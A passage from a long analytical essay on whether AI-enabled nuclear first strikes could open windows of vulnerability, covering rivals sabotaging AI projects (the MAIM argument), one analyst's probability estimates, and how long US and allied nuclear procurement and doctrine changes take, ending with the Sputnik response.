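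Delaney lists several ways this could go wrong. A breakthrough in algorithms could produce a sudden jump, though he would find that surprising because progress has been so steady. Influential people in China also seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence, so China could be working on other designs when the American ones succeed. Even a rival that spied perfectly on a laboratory would not learn how its models will affect the military balance, which is much harder to predict. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost totally disempowered.

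His argument only partly supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani, because the responses he has in mind are attacks on the AI project itself, such as cyberattacks and sabotage. A year's warning might be plenty of time to prepare a cyberattack on a data centre but far too little to build a fleet of dummy launchers. A navy also couldn't tell from news of a leap in AI whether to worry about its submarines or its radio links.

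Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry about interpretation for a different reason. Winter-Levy said nuclear specialists are not necessarily up to date on AI breakthroughs, and the two want governments to bring in more people with current AI knowledge. Until then, the officials who need to recognise the threat may understand it later than most.

### The attacker's own delays

Turning a weapon design into a military capability takes many decisions by many people. Fearon gives the example of an AI that works out how to make drone swarms fight very well. People would still have to set up factories and production processes and settle "a thousand tiny policy decisions" along the way. The armed forces would then face thousands more decisions before they could use the swarms in an operation. The people involved want different things, and each knows facts that the others don't, so they may still disagree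 about the plan even if a smarter AI improves it.

The same would be true of the radar satellites in the earlier example of tracking mobile launchers. An intelligence agency might run the satellites while a separate command controls the missiles. The two would have to agree on how certain an identification must be, how recent it must be, and which officer can retarget a nuclear missile in response. Crews would then have to train on the new procedure. Until they had, the attacker would know where the other side's launchers were but have no reliable way to act on that information.

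AI may also add bureaucracy, which could slow a government that is counting on AI to get ahead of its rivals. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus (2023)* argues that military organisations adopting AI are likely to need more institutional procedures to make automated decisions work, and may end up with unmanageable administrative complexity.

Fearon also compares the limits on collective decisions to the physical law against travelling faster than light. He cites a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of combining people's rankings of several options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem supports his comparison less than it seems to, because one of the conditions is that no single person dictates the result, and a military chain of command doesn't have to meet it. The theorem also has nothing to do with how long a decision takes. Fearon's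 ordinary observations about factories and disagreements are stronger evidence for his argument.

Testing an attack is harder still, because the attacker has to rehearse thousands of steps without alarming the target into striking first, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy explained that trying malware on a real nuclear command network could look like the opening of a war. The attacker therefore has to build a replica, which is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. The attacker also needs lasting access to the real network, and risks discovery as long as that access lasts.

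Rivals can make this testing harder. A missile defence that uses machine learning to separate warheads from decoys needs good data on both. Rivals will hide that data, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest they could also alter their own missile tests to mislead anyone watching. The state building the defence then has to work out which of its recordings to trust, which could take longer than training the system.

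Fearon doubts that the attacker could calculate its odds of success. A disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps and happens only once, so the attacker can't learn from repetition the way operators of an air traffic system, which is also complicated, learn from every day's flights. AI might produce better simulations of a first strike, but it would be very hard to tell whether they were better or badly misleading.

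This objection applies more to destroying weapons than to finding them. A navy can follow a submarine through a whole patrol and check its track when the boat returns to port. After enough patrols, it would have good reason to trust its sensors. But it can't practise attacking all the real targets at once, and ten more years of preparation wouldn't change that. The lack of a full test therefore limits how confident the attacker can ever be, but a leader prepared to accept the remaining risk would not have to wait.

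Political approval might take longest. Winter-Levy noted that the United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, but did not attack it in that time. American leaders thought the public wouldn't stand for a preemptive strike, and they didn't want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. He also thinks leaders have a clear picture of nuclear war and only a vague one of losing an AI race, which should make them reluctant to risk nuclear war to avoid losing the race.

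Any estimate of the window of vulnerability should include these delays. Suppose the attacker needs 3 years for technology and construction, and another 3 for integration, training and approval. Against the defender that needs 8 years, the window is 2 years. Counting only technology and construction would give 5. If institutions delay both sides equally, the delays cancel out and the window depends on other factors.

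There are two reasons to think the two sides' institutional delays would not cancel out completely. The attacker can write doctrine and train crews while its engineers are still working, but the defender's institutions can't start until somebody notices the threat. The attacker may also use its better AI to speed up its own administration. Winter-Levy called the length of the institutional delays "an unknowable question" and said it varies hugely between states and leaders. So he and Lalwani make a strong argument that the attacker will be ready later than its technology is, but they don't estimate how much later.

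### What would prove them wrong

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a fast takeoff could create periods of danger and change their conclusion. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy considered a case in which most of the technical obstacles disappear overnight but the political and institutional ones still hold the attacker back. METR has since found a doubling of progress at Anthropic, which is still far short of a fast takeoff but makes that exception harder to dismiss.

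The other exception they accept is a slow defender, such as the Soviet navy for part of the Cold War. Winter-Levy answers that the stakes are so high that things would have to go wrong for a nuclear state not to give the threat significant attention. But a state can do that and still fail to fund or build countermeasures. Fearon is more careful, and says the speed and effectiveness of countermeasures would depend on many political and organisational circumstances.

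The discovery that would most weaken this case is that a state had tracked all of a rival's submarines and mobile launchers for months with existing sensors, and had confirmed the tracks without the rival suspecting. The attacker would then have much less reason to doubt its targeting, and the defender would have had no new construction to warn it. The attacker would still have to coordinate the strike and persuade a leader to order it, but few other obstacles would remain.

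Cheap countermeasures such as dummy launchers would fail if AI could tell them from real ones for less than they cost to build. Any test of this ability would probably stay secret. The attacker's institutional delays are easier to study, because armed forces are already adopting AI for ordinary work. If the leading military began moving new systems from the laboratory into routine use within months, while its rivals still needed years, its bureaucracy would no longer slow it enough to give them much time to respond.

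## The case that rivals would act before the buildup is finished

Both arguments so far mostly assume that a threatened state responds to a buildup with equipment of its own, even if it is as simple as a net over a road. The state could also change how it operates its existing weapons, or stop the rival's project before it is complete. Neither requires a new weapons programme, so a government that would take 8 years to field new launchers might still respond within a day, before anyone learned whether its procurement could keep up.

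### Responses that bypass procurement

The times below are rough, and they start once a government has decided that the threat is real.

| Response | Time to carry out | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alert level | Hours | Head of government, or senior ministers and commanders |
| Issue an ultimatum | Hours to days | Head of government |
| Delegate launch authority | Days in an emergency, years if officials first write detailed rules | Head of government |
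| Adopt launch on warning | Days to weeks with warning sensors in place, years without | Head of government and nuclear command |
| Attack the rival's facilities | Weeks to months | Head of government and armed forces |
| Sabotage the rival's project | Months to years, mostly to gain access | Head of government and intelligence agencies |
| Agree a treaty | Years | Both governments, and often their legislatures |

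The American alert of October 1973 shows how quickly the action in the top row can happen. During that month's war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Washington a letter warning that he might act alone in the region. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger received it at about 9:35 on the evening of 24 October and called senior officials together an hour later. President Nixon did not attend the meeting. Shortly before midnight, just over two hours after the letter arrived, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, a heightened state of readiness.

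However, an alert suits a crisis that lasts days, because crews tire and aircraft need maintenance. A window of vulnerability could last for years.

Launch on warning can last longer, but it depends on satellites and radars detecting the missiles and on having time to act on their warning. Pimpale notes that submarine-launched missiles on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. He also thinks attackers could use software flaws found by AI to delay or confuse a warning system, even if they couldn't take it over. In *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect nuclear states that fear for their arsenals to drift towards hair-trigger alert and to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

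Delegating launch authority can take years. President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency in May 1957, and his officials were still settling the detailed instructions in 1959. A frightened government could delegate faster by skipping most of that drafting, but the arrangement would be more dangerous.

An attack can also come within a year. In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building, about six months after Israeli intelligence obtained photographs of it. The strike is good evidence of how fast a government can act. But Syria had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case is poor evidence that a government would dare to attack a nuclear power.

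### Sabotaging the AI project

A threatened government could try to disable the AI that makes the buildup possible. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers will do this. A state that built a superintelligence would have its rivals at its mercy if it kept control of the system, and would still endanger them if it lost control, so they have reason to disable the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states that understand this to hold back from a bid for dominance. They call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

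The sabotage would escalate in steps. Once spies had learned what a project was doing, insiders or hackers could quietly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. Training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which would help hide the interference. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the data centres' cooling systems or power plants, first through computer networks and then perhaps with missiles. The final step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

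The leading state, rather than its rivals, has the slow construction programme. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and would cost several hundred billion dollars. A rival could sabotage the site during construction.

Their historical examples are less persuasive. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither attack happened, and the Soviet Union and China both built their arsenals.

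Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could do more than slow AI down. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, and developers might learn to spread training across many sites, so that no single data centre mattered much. But a delay may be all the defender needs. In the invented example where the attacker takes 6 years and the defender 8, delaying the attacker by two years removes its lead.

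Their more worrying objection is that leading AI projects may become so secure, partly through AI, that spies and hackers can no longer do much damage. Threatening missile strikes would then be the only way left to enforce the bargain. A government might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed the rival's most advanced system was training there.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney divides the argument into three premises, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The first is that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, which he gives the 70 percent chance cited earlier. If China expects that, he estimates about a 60 percent chance that it would carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. If those attacks occur, he estimates about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a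 world war.

**0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25**

So Delaney puts the chance that the MAIM argument correctly describes what will happen at about 25 percent. The chance of an attack is higher, because the 25 percent counts only the cases in which Washington gives way. His first two figures imply a 42 percent chance of attacks that cause a serious delay, which leaves about 17 percent for cases in which China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Attempts that cause less than six months' delay would add to the 42 percent. These are one analyst's judgements, and moving all three of his figures down or up by ten points changes the 25 percent to 15 or 39 percent.

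Delaney also collects the main reasons why China might not attack. One is the lack of a clear red line, because the leading country could add computing power in steps too small for any of them to justify an attack. He replies that ambiguity can also deter, since Russia is cautious around NATO airspace without knowing exactly what would get a jet shot down. This explains why the United States might hold back, but it doesn't help Chinese officials decide when to act.

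China might also fear escalation, particularly from missile strikes on American soil. AI data centres are so closely tied to the American economy and armed forces that Washington could mistake a limited attack for the start of a much larger one. This risk is a serious objection to missile strikes but a weaker one to cyberattacks, which states already routinely carry out against one another. China may instead prefer to try to catch up in AI, especially if it can steal the leader's models.

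Delaney thinks China would have to radically rethink its foreign and military policy before launching missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects, which may not happen in time. He adds that such thinking can change quickly, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. A war over Taiwan would also make such strikes seem less outlandish. Even so, sabotage lets a state skip only the funding and manufacturing stages of its reaction cycle. Its officials still have to notice the threat, agree on what it means and accept a course of action they had previously ruled out.

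### Acting early enough

Rivals may have very little time to sabotage the leader's AI. Pimpale argues that sabotage works only if it happens early, because by the time the leader is far ahead, it has already trained AI systems smart enough for the buildup. Wrecking its next training run would not take those systems away. Rivals would therefore have to act well before the satellites and interceptors are ready.

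The defender in the invented 8-year example takes 1 year to notice the threat and another to interpret it and decide what to do. Suppose the attacker finishes training the AI it needs after 18 months and completes the buildup after 6 years. The defender would reach its decision six months too late to sabotage the training, but it would still have four years to attack the factories or satellites. Those targets are physical and often military, so attacking them is more likely to start a war than sabotaging the training would have been.

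Acting early also means acting on weak evidence. A data centre that trains military AI may look much like one that runs a chatbot, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to allow inspections. According to an abstract reposted as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might create especially strong pressure for preventive action, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is. The abstract leaves open which effect would be stronger. If leaders wait for better evidence, the easier, covert options may no longer be available.

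A treaty would be much safer, but it is the slowest response in the table. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the START negotiations in 1982 and signed the treaty in 1991. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that past agreements with serious verification took years of negotiation and basic research, so he wants work on AI verification to start early.

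Pimpale also argues that the leading state has no incentive to sign a treaty that benefits only the other side. He thinks traditional arms control worked only where both sides faced similar burdens. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial answer. A credible threat of sabotage would give the leader something to lose by refusing inspections, though the safest response, a treaty, would then depend on the threat of a more dangerous one. Delaney adds that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI.

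### How slow procurement encourages a first strike

As Pruet and colleagues argue in their OpenAI paper, a nation that believes it has time to develop an answer to an AI-based disruption is less likely to attack first or to escalate in some other way.

In one illustration, one of two nations is permanently behind in AI. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, that nation would lose by attacking and could tolerate the results of waiting. If AI quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting could leave the weaker nation worse off than a preemptive attack would.

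Slow procurement can create the same incentive even when AI improves gradually, because what matters to the threatened government is whether its answer will arrive before the danger does. As a rough rule, attacking looks better than waiting if

**chance the attack works × chance the state's own answer would be late × loss if it is late > expected cost of attacking**

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the loss is 100, the expected cost of attacking is 20, and an attack works half the time. Attacking then looks better once the chance of being late exceeds 40 percent. A state that can field countermeasures in three years might stay below that level, when one that needs eight years would not. The rule leaves out moral objections and treats the cost of a nuclear war as an ordinary number, so it describes an incentive but can't predict what a leader will do.

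This calculation depends on the government's beliefs, which may be wrong. A government that overestimates its own procurement system may wait until the window opens, while one that underestimates it may attack unnecessarily. In the introduction to their edited collection, Kreps and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the political scientist Karl Mueller's chapter: even if an AI-enabled disarming strike is a fantasy, fear that a rival is close to achieving one could lead a state to attack.

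James Fearon, in the same collection, thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if a leader believes the odds have improved. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike first. The fast posture changes make such a crisis harder to survive. Missiles on high alert look like preparation for an attack, and launch on warning leaves only minutes to discover that a warning is false. Pimpale expects states to shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning before any rival completes the buildup they fear.

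So a threatened state may still be able to respond if its procurement is slow, but the delay pushes it towards the responses most likely to start a war or cause an accident.

Some analysts at RAND would rather reduce the pressure on rivals to act. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Restraint matters as much as resilience because, if the leading state only made its data centres harder to sabotage, a lagging rival would lose one of its quick responses without gaining a safer one, and might depend even more on launch on warning.

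Russia could be in that position. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack AI projects, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. It also has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, which it could put on alert.

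## How long nuclear establishments take to decide, pay and build

The defender in the earlier examples needed 8 years to respond, a number invented for easy arithmetic. Real nuclear programmes usually take longer. If current schedules hold, the next American missile submarine will enter service almost 20 years after the Pentagon approved early work on it, and Britain's will do so about 25 years after its government proposed it.

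Those totals include time spent on legal procedure, waiting for the next budget, officials' decisions and engineering. A worried legislature can waive a budget rule quickly, but a new missile still has to go through flight tests. So the speed of a response to an AI-driven buildup depends heavily on how much of the total is engineering.

The record also leaves out the start of the reaction cycle. Intelligence agencies don't publish how long they take to notice a threat or agree on what it means, so any measurement has to begin with the decision to ask for money.

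### Two years to get the money

The US Department of Defense settles what to buy through planning, programming, budgeting and execution, usually shortened to PPBE. In planning, the department's leaders set priorities. In programming, the armed services turn those priorities into five-year spending plans. Budgeting turns the first year of the plans into a request to Congress, and execution is the actual spending. For fiscal 2024, the dates ran as follows:

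| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Planning for fiscal 2024 is under way |
| Summer 2022 | The armed services hand in their five-year plans |
| Autumn 2022 | The defense secretary's staff and the White House budget office review them |
| March 2023 | President Biden sends the request to Congress |
| 1 October 2023 | The fiscal year begins with no defence appropriation |
| 23 March 2024 | Biden signs the appropriation |
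| 30 September 2026 | Last day to commit most of the year's procurement money to contracts |

A new programme therefore waited about two years between guidance and its first funding, as the invented example allowed. The wait could be longer if the need arose at the wrong time. Suppose analysts had convinced a general of a new threat in September 2022, just after the services submitted their plans. The general's response would normally have gone into the fiscal 2025 budget. Congress never passed a regular defence appropriation for that year, but it passed a full-year stopgap in March 2025, about 30 months after the general's decision.

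In March 2024, a commission set up by Congress recommended replacing PPBE, the Pentagon's budget process, with a system that would merge programming and budgeting, group spending by military capability instead of by individual programme, and let some new work begin under a stopgap budget. These recommendations have been only partly adopted. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Pentagon announced in November 2025 that it would move towards managing weapons in groups, and Congress supported the idea in its defence law for fiscal 2026. When the assessment came out in July, the Pentagon was still managing its investments one programme at a time.

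The budget process can also push officials into choosing too early. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes waste in weapons buying as the loss of billions of dollars and "decades of time". According to Legis1's summary of the report, programmes have to secure long-term money before military leaders fully understand what they need. Officials then hurry to sign large contracts so that nobody moves the money to another programme. Committing this early would be a mistake when the nature of a threat is unclear. For example, a navy that had committed its money to quieter submarines would struggle to redirect that money if it learned that the real danger was to its radio links.

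### What a stopgap budget does to new programmes

When Congress hasn't passed a budget by the start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds the government at roughly last year's rate. Between fiscal 2010 and fiscal 2025, the Pentagon started every year except 2019 under one. Under the usual terms, the Pentagon can't start new programmes or raise production rates.

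Stopgap funding therefore does little harm to a submarine already under construction, but a countermeasure to something discovered last year may have to wait for months, even though a government responding to a new threat needs it more urgently.

Congress can make exceptions, as it did in a September 2020 stopgap funding bill that let the Navy start building the first Columbia-class missile submarine on time. The Navy signed the construction contract in November, before the regular defence appropriation became law at the end of December. The exception is good evidence that legal delays shrink when legislators agree that a programme matters. But the submarine programme already had ten years of support, and a three-month-old proposal for decoy launchers would have less.

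If Congress doesn't pass even a stopgap funding bill, parts of the government close. GAO found that the shutdown of autumn 2025 delayed planning documents for the Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile until February 2026. The delay was small, but its cause was unrelated to the missile.

### The twelve-year average

According to GAO, a major programme now takes just over 12 years to deliver a first capability. GAO counts from the programme's formal start to *initial operational capability*, which usually means that some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. Of the 75 major programmes in the portfolio, 43 had reached that point, after an average of 11 years. Another 17 had not, and their schedules average 149 months (about 12.4 years), which matches GAO's headline figure.

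Those 17 schedules are probably optimistic. Six programmes have no new date, mostly because of long delays, so they are excluded from the average. Eight others postponed tests or production decisions in the past year but kept the delivery dates that depend on them.

An average delivery time also excludes programmes that deliver nothing. In the year GAO reviewed, the Army cancelled its M-10 Booker combat vehicle after more than seven years of development, and the Navy cut its order for a new frigate from 20 ships to two after more than five years. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling the new ground-control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion. A threatened state that had relied on one of these programmes would have had to start again.

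The 75 programmes include helicopters, radars and transport ships, so the average isn't specific to nuclear forces. It also leaves out the years of study before a programme formally exists and the years of production after the first few weapons reach their crews. Both periods can be very long for nuclear weapons.

### Six nuclear programmes

The table starts each programme at an early official commitment and ends it at first service on the schedules current in November 2026.

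| Programme | Early commitment | First service | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel missile (US) | Early technology work approved, August 2016 | Early 2030s | About 15 to 17 |
| Columbia submarine (US) | Early technology work approved, January 2011 | October 2030 | Almost 20 |
| B-21 bomber (US) | Bomber requirement in a defence review, February 2006 | 2027 | About 21 |
| W80-4 warhead (US) | Concept study, 2014 | November 2030, with its missile | About 16 |
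| Dreadnought submarine (UK) | Government white paper, December 2006 | Early 2030s | About 25 |
| Third-generation missile submarine (France) | Development launched, February 2021 | 2035 | About 14 |

The starting points aren't equivalent, because governments announce their intentions at different stages. Differences of two or three years between rows mean very little.

**Sentinel** will replace the Minuteman III missiles in silos across the Great Plains. The Air Force won approval for full development in September 2020 and planned to have the first missiles in service by 2029. The expected cost then rose from $77.7 billion to about $160 billion, largely because of the silos and launch centres, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026). An overrun of that size triggers the Nunn-McCurdy law, which requires the Pentagon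 to cancel the programme or certify that the country needs it. The Pentagon kept Sentinel in July 2024 but revoked the 2020 approval.

The Air Force expects a new approval for the Sentinel ICBM by the end of 2026, more than six years after the programme was first approved to enter the same phase. The general in charge said in September that this was still on track but that he wasn't "anywhere near a number" on cost, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026). Engineers kept working throughout, so not all of that time was lost. But a lot of engineering remains. GAO found that the programme had written about 18 percent of the software and that four of its 15 critical technologies were mature.

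The **Columbia** submarine programme shows how much construction can speed up. In the spring of 2026, the lead submarine had about four years of work left at the yard's weekly pace, according to Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who runs the Navy's submarine programmes (Gossrow, 2026, *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery*). The Navy and the builder, Electric Boat, brought in 24-hour shifts, higher wages, better shipyard equipment and closer work with suppliers. Weekly output has since risen to almost 2.5 times the early-2026 pace. At that rate, work that would have taken four years at the old pace would take about 19 months.

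Delivery in 2028, a year later than the original target, is now plausible again. Gaucher warned that the yard has to keep up the pace, and GAO points out that workers run out of room to move as a hull fills with equipment. If the recovery holds, it will save about two years compared with April's worst case, which is about a tenth of the total length of a programme that began in 2011. Generous and colleagues based their argument about submarines on a 2031 completion date, which is later than both the Navy's target and the March 2029 estimate that GAO reports.

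The B-21 originated in the Pentagon's 2006 defence review, which called for a new long-range bomber by 2018. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the first attempt in 2009 and approved a new one in 2011. Northrop Grumman won the contract in October 2015, but a protest by the losing companies delayed work until February 2016. The bomber first flew in 2023 and dropped its first weapon in a test this month. Trevithick (2026), in *B-21 Raider Has Released Its First Weapon*, describes the schedule for entering service in 2027 as tight.

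Even then, the Air Force will have only a handful of aircraft. Cook (2026), in *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes major weapons milestone*, reports that it wants at least 100. The builder plans to eventually make seven a year, according to Antena 3's *SUA accelerează lansarea celui mai nou bombardier invizibil*, a Romanian account of a Fox News report. At that rate, building 100 would take more than 14 years. The same account quotes an Air Force general saying that a one-off $4.5 billion in 2025 sped up the purchase by about 25 percent. The Air Force has an interest in reporting good news, but the claim is believable because extra money can pay for tools and workers once the design is settled.

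The W80-4 is a life extension, meaning engineers refurbish an existing warhead instead of designing a new one. It will arm the Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile, the Long Range Standoff weapon. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. The W80-4 will take longer, since its concept study began in 2014 and the first production unit is due in fiscal 2027. It then can't be deployed until the missile is ready. The Department of Energy runs the warhead programme and the Air Force runs the missile programme, so a delay in either department holds up both.

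The British government's 2006 white paper estimated that the first Dreadnought submarine would take 17 years to reach its first patrol, in 2024. In 2010, a new government looking for savings delayed the patrol to 2028, and Parliament did not approve building four boats until 2016. The first patrol is now expected in the early 2030s. The Dreadnought class shares a missile compartment design with the US Columbia class, which saves money but ties the two programmes together.

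**France** looks quicker, though its 14-year figure excludes studies from before 2021. Its Cherbourg shipyard has also built nuclear submarines with few breaks, which may partly explain the difference. American programmes have suffered from long gaps. Columbia is the US Navy's first all-new submarine design in about 24 years, and officials planning the next attack submarine told GAO that a gap of roughly 25 years in such design work has left the workforce short of skills. A state responding to a sudden threat would start with its existing workforce.

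### Changing doctrine

Doctrine is the last stage of the reaction cycle. The main American statement of nuclear policy is the Nuclear Posture Review, which administrations completed in September 1994, January 2002, April 2010, February 2018 and October 2022, at intervals of under five to just over eight years. Every review came in the first two years of a new presidency, so the timing follows elections rather than changes in the threats the country faces.

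A president can act without waiting for a review, as George H. W. Bush did in September 1991 when he took American bombers off alert overnight. Changing detailed plans takes much longer. After the 2010 review, President Obama took until June 2013 to issue new guidance on how the armed forces should plan to use nuclear weapons. Biden issued his in March 2024, 17 months after his administration published its review. Military staffs then had to rewrite the war plans to match.

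The time from a nuclear review to a change in forces varies widely. The Trump administration's 2018 review proposed two new weapons. One was a low-yield version of a warhead that American submarines already carried, and the Navy deployed it by the end of 2019, less than two years after the review. The other was a nuclear cruise missile for submarines and ships. The Biden administration tried to cancel it in 2022, and Congress then ordered the Pentagon to field it by September 2034. GAO reports that the programme formally started in December 2025 and that the Navy hopes for a limited capability by September 2032.

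The cruise missile will take under nine years by GAO's method of counting, faster than average, but more than 16 years counted from the review that proposed it. Nearly eight of those years passed before the programme existed, mostly because two administrations and Congress disagreed about whether to have the missile.

The warhead was fast because it needed no new missile, submarine or base. The cruise missile needs a launcher, a fire-control system and a modified warhead. The Virginia-class submarines that are to carry it don't operate with nuclear weapons now, so their crews and bases will need new arrangements too. A threatened state that wants a quick countermeasure should therefore look first at what it can modify. But the warhead is an unusually favourable case, because the decade that Generous and colleagues describe as typical also applies to modifications.

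### Which delays a frightened government could remove

The Long Range Standoff missile has been delayed by the budget calendar, by Air Force leaders' priorities and by physical problems. A government shutdown held up its paperwork, and the leaders decided to stretch production by a year because money was short. The old bombers that launch the test missiles are often out of order, and GAO says this and other flight-test problems have delayed the programme by four months.

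**Legal and calendar delays** are the easiest to shorten, as the 2020 exception for Columbia showed. The emergency routes covered in "Emergency powers and fast-track acquisition" exist mainly to shorten them. But removing these delays alone might save only two or three years. The B-21 protest, a purely legal delay, took less than four months of a 21-year programme.

**Deliberation** takes much more time. Almost ten of the B-21's 21 years passed before the Air Force chose a builder, although some technical work was under way. The Pentagon has tried to shorten this stage by giving a single general authority over its biggest Air Force programmes. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) says the aim is to reduce "decision latency", and that questions several organisations used to handle one after another will be answered faster. The post was created only in August 2025, so there is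 little evidence yet of whether it works.

Hurrying a decision can also cause worse delays later, because some deliberation is there to catch mistakes. The Navy began building its new frigate before the design was stable, and the years it then spent on design problems helped end the programme. GAO similarly criticises the cruise missile and its W80-4 warhead for entering development with immature technologies.

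**Engineering** is the hardest stage to shorten. The Columbia shipyard shows that people can shorten some of it, but testing is harder to speed up. The Long Range Standoff programme flew nine test flights between October 2024 and early 2026 and has 27 left before operational testing in September 2027. It will have to fly more than twice as often, using the same unreliable bombers. The Sentinel programme brought its first flight forward from March 2028 to 2027 by launching from a pad above ground. But the first launch from a silo, which is how the missile would be used, has slipped from March 2028 to the spring of 2030.

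Even with no delay between the idea and the contract, the B-21 bomber would have needed more than 11 years, three years longer than the whole 8-year reaction cycle in Pimpale's invented example. If a defender needed an entirely new weapon and took GAO's 12 years instead of 8, Pimpale's attacker, who needs 2 to 5 years, would have a window of 7 to 10 years. A defender who could respond as the Navy did with its low-yield warhead would need about 3 years, counting the year the administration spent on the review, so the window would last a year at most.

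The longer figures are probably too pessimistic, because they describe peacetime replacements for old systems that still work. The Navy's timetable for Columbia follows the retirement of the Ohio-class submarines, and in 2012 the Obama administration delayed buying the first boat by two years to save money. The Navy has also pushed the purchase of its next attack submarine from 2035 to 2040 because of budget limits. Governments chose to wait in these cases, and one that expected to lose its deterrent presumably wouldn't. The American missile programmes of the late 1950s, covered in "What Sputnik and other Cold War shocks show", moved much faster, but most of the engineers who worked on them have long since retired.

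The figures are also for the wrong country in many of the scenarios in this debate, where the United States is the attacker and Russia or China is the defender. Russian and Chinese schedules, covered in "Whether autocracies react faster than democracies", matter more for estimating how long the defender would take to respond. The American record is better evidence about the attacker's delays. For example, the US Navy is buying a new class of ship to collect undersea sound data, which hunting submarines depends on. GAO reports that the first ship is now due in July 2031, four years later than scheduled in the previous budget, and that its functional design was about 20 percent complete in January.

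## What Sputnik and other Cold War shocks show

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Just over three years later, the United States had a new kind of nuclear missile on patrol at sea. None of the six programmes in the previous section's table was nearly as fast, so Sputnik is the best precedent for the claim that a frightened government can respond quickly. However, the missile was already in development when Sputnik was launched, and the threat was much smaller than Americans feared.

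### From the launch to the missiles

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August 1957 | Moscow announces a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) |
| 4 October 1957 | Sputnik reaches orbit |
| 7 November 1957 | The Gaither panel, a group of outside experts, gives President Eisenhower its report on surviving a nuclear attack |
| 22 January 1958 | The National Security Council discusses missile priorities |
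| 7 February 1958 | The Pentagon creates ARPA, its advanced research agency |
| 11 February 1958 | Eisenhower signs a supplementary defence appropriation of about $1.3 billion |
| February 1958 | The Pentagon approves development of Minuteman, a solid-fuelled ICBM |
| 29 July 1958 | Eisenhower signs the law creating NASA |
| 2 September 1958 | Eisenhower signs the National Defense Education Act, which funds study in science, mathematics and languages |
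| 15 November 1960 | The submarine *George Washington* leaves on the first patrol with Polaris missiles |
| October 1962 | The first Minuteman missiles go on alert |

The August announcement was the more important military news, because the United States had not yet flown an ICBM successfully, but the satellite caused the alarm. Senator Stuart Symington demanded a special session of Congress. According to American Heritage, Eisenhower refused, and he turned down a televised speech because he didn't want to seem alarmist. Instead, he held a press conference five days after the launch.

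Eisenhower signed the supplementary appropriation about four months after Sputnik, whereas a new programme today waits about two years for its first funding. But the appropriation was only around 3 percent of a year's defence spending. The Gaither panel, which had started work months before Sputnik, wanted some $44 billion over several years, more than half of it for fallout shelters, and Eisenhower rejected most of that. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sided with him against the Air Force, which wanted drastic measures. The official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concludes that the administration dealt with the supposed missile gap without massive spending.

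So the dates in the table show how fast a government moved when it was worried but still careful with money, and a more frightened government might have moved faster.

### What Sputnik started and what it sped up

Sputnik's clearest results were new institutions. The U.S. Air Force's *An Air Force History* traces ARPA and NASA to the policy changes that followed the launch, and Macmillan's *The Nuclear Arms Race*, a textbook, also presents the education act as a response. But Shanahan's *Eisenhower's Parallel Track* (2014) disputes the usual view that Eisenhower's space policy was simply a reaction to the satellite. In any case, work on the weapons had all begun before the launch, and a student who took up physics in 1958 with a federal loan couldn't help with a missile due in 1960.

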